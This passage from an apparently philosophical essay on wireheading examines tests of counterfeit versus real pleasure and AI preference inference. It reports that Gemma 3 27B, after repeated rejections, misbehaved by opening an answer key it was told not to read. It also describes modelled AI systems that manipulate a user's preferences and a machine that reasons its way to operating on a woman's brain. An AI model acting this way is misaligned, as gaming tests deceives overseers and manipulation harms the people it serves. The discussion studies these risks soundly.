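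Jhaveri and colleagues reply that researchers can at least check whether several measures rise and fall together and whether they predict behaviour in new situations. They tried this on Gemma 3 27B by repeatedly rejecting its answers. After four rejections of its replies to ordinary requests, another model rated Gemma's frustration at 4.6 out of 10, compared with 0.3 without rejections. Seven rejections raised Gemma's rate of misbehaviour in later tests from 49 to 65 percent, mostly because it opened an answer key it had been told not to read.

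However, the measures only partly agreed. On impossible puzzles, Gemma's replies sounded very frustrated, but the frustration measured in its internal activity barely changed. When the rejections ended, its replies calmed down at once, but its answers to a mood questionnaire stayed negative. The internal measurements helped predict misbehaviour, while the frustration in its replies did not. This is a reason to be wary of judging euphorics by how cheerful a model sounds.

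Even perfect agreement wouldn't settle whether the machine feels any pleasure. Jhaveri and colleagues answer Xiao's criticism by defining functional welfare by its power to explain behaviour, so a machine could have plenty of it and feel nothing. If the machine feels nothing, a hedonist would say that a euphoric image does it no good, however reliably it chooses the image.

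## How to tell counterfeit value from real value

We can usually be confident that people feel pleasure, which we can't be with language models, but we may still doubt what that pleasure is worth. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several tests of its worth, some of them in work on other subjects, and each test gets some cases wrong. These tests are based on where the feeling came from, whether it depends on something good, whether it delivers what it promised, whether the person would still want it if fully informed, and whether the person approves of it.

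### Where the feeling came from

The simplest test is whether the feeling arose in the normal way. Tomasik relies on something like this when he defines wireheading as faking reward signals. These signals travel through the body as electrical impulses and chemicals, which a wire or a drug can imitate.

But a pleasure with a normal origin can still track no real good, as some of Tomasik's own examples show. A superstitious person performs a ritual and feels relieved because they believe it has improved their prospects. Their relief comes from a belief, as relief normally does, but the belief is false.

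It is also unclear how far back to trace the causes of someone's happiness. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Sally, who had been timid and unhappy for most of her life and began taking the antidepressant Prozac in her forties. She then negotiated a promotion after eighteen years in the same job, fell in love and got married. Her husband and her work make her happy in the ordinary way, but she probably wouldn't have had either without the drug. Sally passes the test if it considers only the immediate causes of her happiness. Counting the drug as well would make her fail, but the same rule would also fail anyone who is happy with a partner they needed a glass of wine to ask out.

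### Whether it depends on the good

A better test comes from the theory of knowledge. Nozick (1981), in *Philosophical Explanations*, argued that knowing something means having a belief that tracks the truth. If your weather app is stuck on "rain", you may be right that it is raining today, but you don't know it, because you would believe the same thing on a dry day. Nozick's conditions carry over to pleasure with little change. A pleasure tracks some good if:

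1. the good is present;
2. the person feels the pleasure;
3. if the good were absent, the person would not feel it;
4. if circumstances were slightly different but the good were still present, the person would still feel it.

The third condition is the most important. Philosophers call the version for beliefs "sensitivity", and according to Becker and Black's *The resilience of sensitivity*, Fred Dretske and Alvin Goldman put forward similar ideas in the 1970s. Heroin fails this condition because it feels good whatever is happening in the user's life. An electrode also fails it, even if something good happens to be present. Suppose a wirehead's sister, who loves her, is sitting beside her. The pleasure coincides with a real good, but it would be the same if the sister left.

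The condition covers only those situations without the good that are otherwise most like the actual one. If your best friend stopped liking you, she would probably stop calling rather than put on a flawless act for thirty years. You would notice, so your enjoyment of her company tracks her affection, even though such an act is conceivable. This restriction is an advantage because, without it, the mere possibility of an experience machine would make every pleasure suspect.

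The conditions need some repairs. Suppose a woman enjoys her friends' company but would turn to heroin if she lost them. She would then feel pleasure without friends, so the third condition wrongly implies that her present enjoyment doesn't track friendship. The condition should instead ask whether she would still feel pleasure *by the same route* without them. Nozick similarly revised his account of knowledge to include the method by which a person forms a belief.

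The fourth condition is too strict, since someone who enjoys one good novel need not enjoy them all. A Harvard course handout, *Nozick on Free Will and Tracking Value* (2019), explains that Nozick met a similar problem when he extended tracking from beliefs to right actions. A person who gives to one worthy charity might have given to another, and this is no fault. So Nozick required only that people avoid an act if it isn't permitted and do it if it is mandatory. The equivalent for pleasure would be to feel none in what harms us and some in what we badly need, while being free to enjoy other things or not.

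These repairs may not be enough, since *Where Tracking Loses Traction* (Barrington, 2020) presents 13 counterexamples to Nozick's theory of knowledge. A more basic problem for pleasure is that someone has to say which good it should track. The pleasure of a diet drink, for example, tracks sweetness but not sugar.

### How fakes weaken a signal

Even if we know which good matters, we can rarely check for it every time we enjoy something. We rely instead on pleasure being a generally reliable sign of that good, and fakes make it less reliable, much as forged notes make a currency harder to trust.

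Suppose that half of the things a person might try are good for them, and that 90 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones are pleasant. Out of 1,000 things, 450 of the 500 good ones and 50 of the 500 bad ones are pleasant. A pleasant thing therefore has a 90 percent chance of being good (450 out of 500).

Now suppose that only a tenth of the things on offer are good, and that the makers of the bad ones have learned to make 90 percent of them pleasant. Out of 1,000 things, 90 of the 100 good ones are pleasant, and so are 810 of the 900 bad ones. A pleasant thing now has only a 10 percent chance of being good.

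In general, if *g* is the share of things that are good and *f* is the share of bad things that please, the chance that a pleasant thing is good is

0.9*g* / (0.9*g* + *f*(1 − *g*))

The table separates the two changes.

| Share of things that are good | Share of bad things that please | Chance that a pleasant thing is good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 50% |
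| 10% | 90% | 10% |

The two middle rows both give a 50 percent chance that the thing is good, but they describe very different situations. In one, good things are rare but fakes seldom please, so pleasure is still useful evidence and raises the chance from 10 to 50 percent. In the other, fakes please as often as the real thing, so pleasure is useless as evidence and the chance stays at 50 percent, where it was before the person felt anything.

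A second, independent check helps a lot. Suppose the person in the worst case also has a check like the gut's sugar sensor, and it accepts 90 percent of good things and 10 percent of bad ones. It accepts 81 of the 90 pleasant good things and 81 of the 810 pleasant bad ones, so the chance that a pleasant thing it accepts is good is back to 50 percent. Makers can undo this improvement if they learn to fool the second check too.

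### Whether it keeps its promise

Another way to check a pleasure is to see what follows from it. In *The Construction Of Good* (1929), the philosopher John Dewey distinguished what is satisfying from what is satisfactory. Calling a meal satisfying only reports a fact about it, like calling it sour, while calling it satisfactory predicts that it "will do", meaning that it will keep serving its purpose. Dewey thought an unexamined enjoyment is only a possible value. It becomes an actual one when people understand what it depends on and what it leads to, and pursue it for those reasons.

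Heroin fails this test if it seems to offer relief but leads to craving. Sally's antidepressant passes because the confidence it gave her led to a better job and a marriage.

It is often hard to say what good a pleasure is supposed to bring, though. A boiled sweet might be supposed to provide nourishment, or only a few minutes of sweetness. Some pleasures also come too late to lead to anything else. Morphine may make a dying man comfortable on his last evening, and hardly anyone would call that comfort counterfeit. And if a pleasure is good because of what it brings, we have to judge whether that result is good. If we call the result good because people enjoy it, we have to apply the same test to that enjoyment.

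Dewey argues that even people who equate value with enjoyment admit that some tastes deserve cultivation, which makes no sense if one liking is as good as another. A hedonist can easily reply that learning to like vegetables is worth the trouble because it leads to more pleasure over a lifetime, not because the pleasure of vegetables is of a better kind.

### Whether the desire survives full knowledge

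In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a way to test whether it is rational to want something for its own sake, without first deciding what is good. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, although it excludes much of what therapists do. Nobody may use their prestige, praise or blame, offer rewards, or put the person in an artificially relaxed state, because any of these could bring in someone else's values. The desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

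The test suits wireheading because counterfeits usually depend on ignorance. Someone who learns that their friends are paid actors may well stop wanting to see them, but a dieter can read the label on a diet drink every day and still want the drink.

The trouble is that some desires persist whatever a person knows about them. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett gives the example of an alcoholic who has lost his family, his job and his friends, knows why, and still wants to drink. By Brandt's definition, his desire is rational. Brandt himself acknowledged that people learn some desires so firmly in early life that nothing will extinguish them, and he counted these as rational. The woman who begged her relatives to keep her electrode's controls from her also knew what the stimulation was doing to her and still wanted it.

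Sennett suggests that three categories might be better than two. A desire would be irrational if facts weaken it, rational if facts create or strengthen it, and neither if facts leave it unchanged. This is an improvement, since the alcoholic's craving no longer counts as rational. But the craving doesn't count as irrational either, and it falls in the same category as many harmless likings, such as a taste for mint.

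The test can also destroy good desires. A person who vividly pictured the contents of their stomach at every meal might lose interest in good food. This can happen because, as Sennett complains more generally, Brandt asks only how a desire responds to the facts, not how it should respond.

### Approval before and after

It is hard to rely on a person's own judgment to tell counterfeit value from real value, because wireheading changes that judgment. For example, an agent that rewrites its own utility function can approve of everything afterwards.

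People often rely on later approval, and sensibly. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes deciding to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she would be glad of it the next day. She contrasts this with a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and seriously harm her, but leave her glad she had taken it. Nobody would treat that gladness as a reason to take the drug.

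Harman proposes a principle that might explain the difference. If you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be in a worse position then to know the facts or evaluate them, you should have that preference now. The second condition rules out the drug. It would also rule out the electrode if the electrode makes people worse at evaluating their lives, but a contented wirehead denies that it does. So a person's later approval counts only once we have decided, on other grounds, that the person will be a good judge by then.

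Even reasonable gladness about a choice may not show that the choice was right. In another of Harman's cases, a fourteen-year-old considers having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad she did, but if she waits, she will probably be glad of that too. She can't use her later approval to decide what to do, because she can expect it either way.

Judging beforehand has its own problems. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies them with simple models of an AI system that can change what a person wants. In one model, the system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who rates being shown them at −100 before he has seen any and at +100 once they have converted him. If the system aims to satisfy Bob's final preferences, it converts him even when it has only one step. If it aims to satisfy his preferences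 at each moment, it loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it is ahead after three steps.

A system that sticks to Bob's initial preferences will leave him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him one, and convert him back if he changes his mind. In another model, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him one.

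Requiring approval before and afterwards avoids some of these results. It rejects any electrode that people would refuse in advance. But it also rejects schooling for a child who doesn't want to go, however grateful the child is later, and it accepts the electrode for someone who has only ever wanted pleasure. Carroll and colleagues consider a stricter rule that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case, this rule permits only doing nothing. They compare eight standards and find that every one either permits bad influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

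Later approval remains a popular test of real value. One requirement in Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) is that people's final preferences should not leave them wishing things had gone some other way that was readily available. The paper adds other requirements, including limits on manipulation and on conflict between people's immediate wants and their deeper commitments. Without these, the best way to meet the first requirement might be to make people easy to please.

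### Six cases

The table shows how the tests apply to some ordinary cases, assuming the heroin user becomes addicted, the person consuming sweetener is dieting, the antidepressant relieves real depression, and the game takes up more time than the player intended. The verdicts are judgements about typical people, not findings from studies.

| Case | Normal origin? | Tracks a good? | Delivers later? | Survives full knowledge? | Approval before and after? |
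|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | No | No | No | Often, as a craving | Rarely before, varies after |
| Zero-calorie sweetener | Partly: normal receptors, substitute molecule | Sweetness yes, sugar no | Yes, sweetness without calories | Yes | Both |
| A novel | Partly: normal feelings, imaginary events | A good story yes, real events no | Yes | Yes | Both |
| An antidepressant that works | No, or only at one remove | Yes, if moods still respond to events | Yes | Yes | Usually both |
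| An absorbing video game | Partly: real challenge, artificial rewards | Skill yes, progress in life no | Fun yes, often little else | Varies | Often before, less often after |
| Contraception | Yes | Closeness yes, conception no | Yes | Yes | Both |

The origin test is the least reliable. It groups the antidepressant with heroin, although the tests of tracking, later delivery and approval all separate them. People who take the most common antidepressants often report that rejection and disappointment still hurt, but less and for a shorter time. Because their feelings still respond to events, these drugs pass the tracking test, which a drug that kept people equally cheerful at a wedding and a funeral would fail.

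Brandt's test gives the wrong answer about heroin because it treats a craving that nothing can remove in the same way as a considered wish. In four of the six cases, the result of the tracking test depends on which good we choose. The video game is the hardest case, and probably should be, because much depends on whether the player has given up friends or sleep to play it.

People accept different parts of the table depending on which of the three views of pleasure they hold. Those who think of pleasure as a signal care mainly about the tracking column. On the best version of their view, whether a pleasure passes depends on what each person relies on it to show. The sweetener, the novel and contraception all pass this test. The game fails only for players who take a rising score as a sign that their lives are going well, and heroin fails only for users who take its warmth as a similar sign.

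Those who think that value lies in the world disagree about the last two columns. Desire theorists can accept them with some adjustments, because both columns concern what people want. They may then have to approve of heroin for a user who knows everything about it and wanted it all along. Objective-list theorists would say that neither knowledge nor approval can make up for having no friends. They would ask whether heroin or the game leaves room for other goods. They have no reason to object to contraception.

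Hedonists reject the first two columns as tests of what a pleasure is worth. They think heroin's pleasure is as real as a novel's, and they object to the misery that follows. They can use the later-delivery column, but only to predict further pleasure and pain.

### What behaviour cannot show

Most of these verdicts assume that we already know what the person wants. An outsider, or a machine trying to serve that person, cannot work this out from behavior alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is true even for an observer who knows how the person would act in every possible situation.

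We can divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's good sense and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner, such as one that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. A man who eats breakfast every day may like breakfast and choose sensibly, or he may hate it and reliably choose what he hates.

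Scientists normally deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation, but here that doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

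A short program can construct each of these absurd explanations from the behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than these because it has to describe human biases in detail. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a sensible explanation produces another that is about as simple and fits the behaviour just as well.

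They then apply this to wireheading. Suppose a machine can either leave a woman alone or operate on her brain so that she pursues something new, as the surgeon did with the musician. There are three explanations for her behaviour after the operation. One is that she is rational throughout and her values include the new pursuit whenever she has had the operation, so the machine fulfils them. Another is that the operation took away her rationality but, by coincidence, left her doing what those values require. The third is that she has the same values as before, and the operation forces her to act against them. All three predict the same behaviour. Asking her isn't enough by itself to tell which is right, because her answer is also behaviour, and the operation may have changed it.

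A machine could do harm even if it thought the last explanation was almost certainly right. Suppose that leaving the woman alone is worth 10 by either account of her values. After the operation, her life is worth 9 by her old values and 200 by the new ones, which are very easy to satisfy. If the machine gives the new values a 1 percent chance of being correct, the operation's expected value is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91. This is more than 10, so the machine operates.

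People often judge one another's wants with some success. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. For wireheading, one useful assumption is that changing what someone pursues by operating on their brain doesn't by itself change what is good for them. Another is that people judge a drug less reliably while they are on it. Both are plausible, but they are partly claims about value, and someone who thinks the musician's new desires are as good as her old ones will reject the first.

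Looking at a person's internal reasoning can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he has been betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has a better hand. She would call in both cases, but an observer who could see her reasoning could tell which she wanted.

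The variable names in a computer program might show which parts represent its values, if the names mean what they seem to mean. Brains have no such labels, though researchers can distinguish activity linked to wanting from activity linked to liking. That distinction helps, but someone still has to decide which of the two shows what a person values.

An observer also needs a baseline, because every influence changes people a little. Armstrong and Mindermann's definition of overriding someone's values has no natural baseline, so a machine that merely fails to make a person perfectly rational counts as overriding them. Carroll and colleagues compare what happens with how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. By that measure, the surgeon and whoever taught the musician to play both clearly influenced her, so the measure alone doesn't distinguish the surgeon's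 influence from the teacher's.
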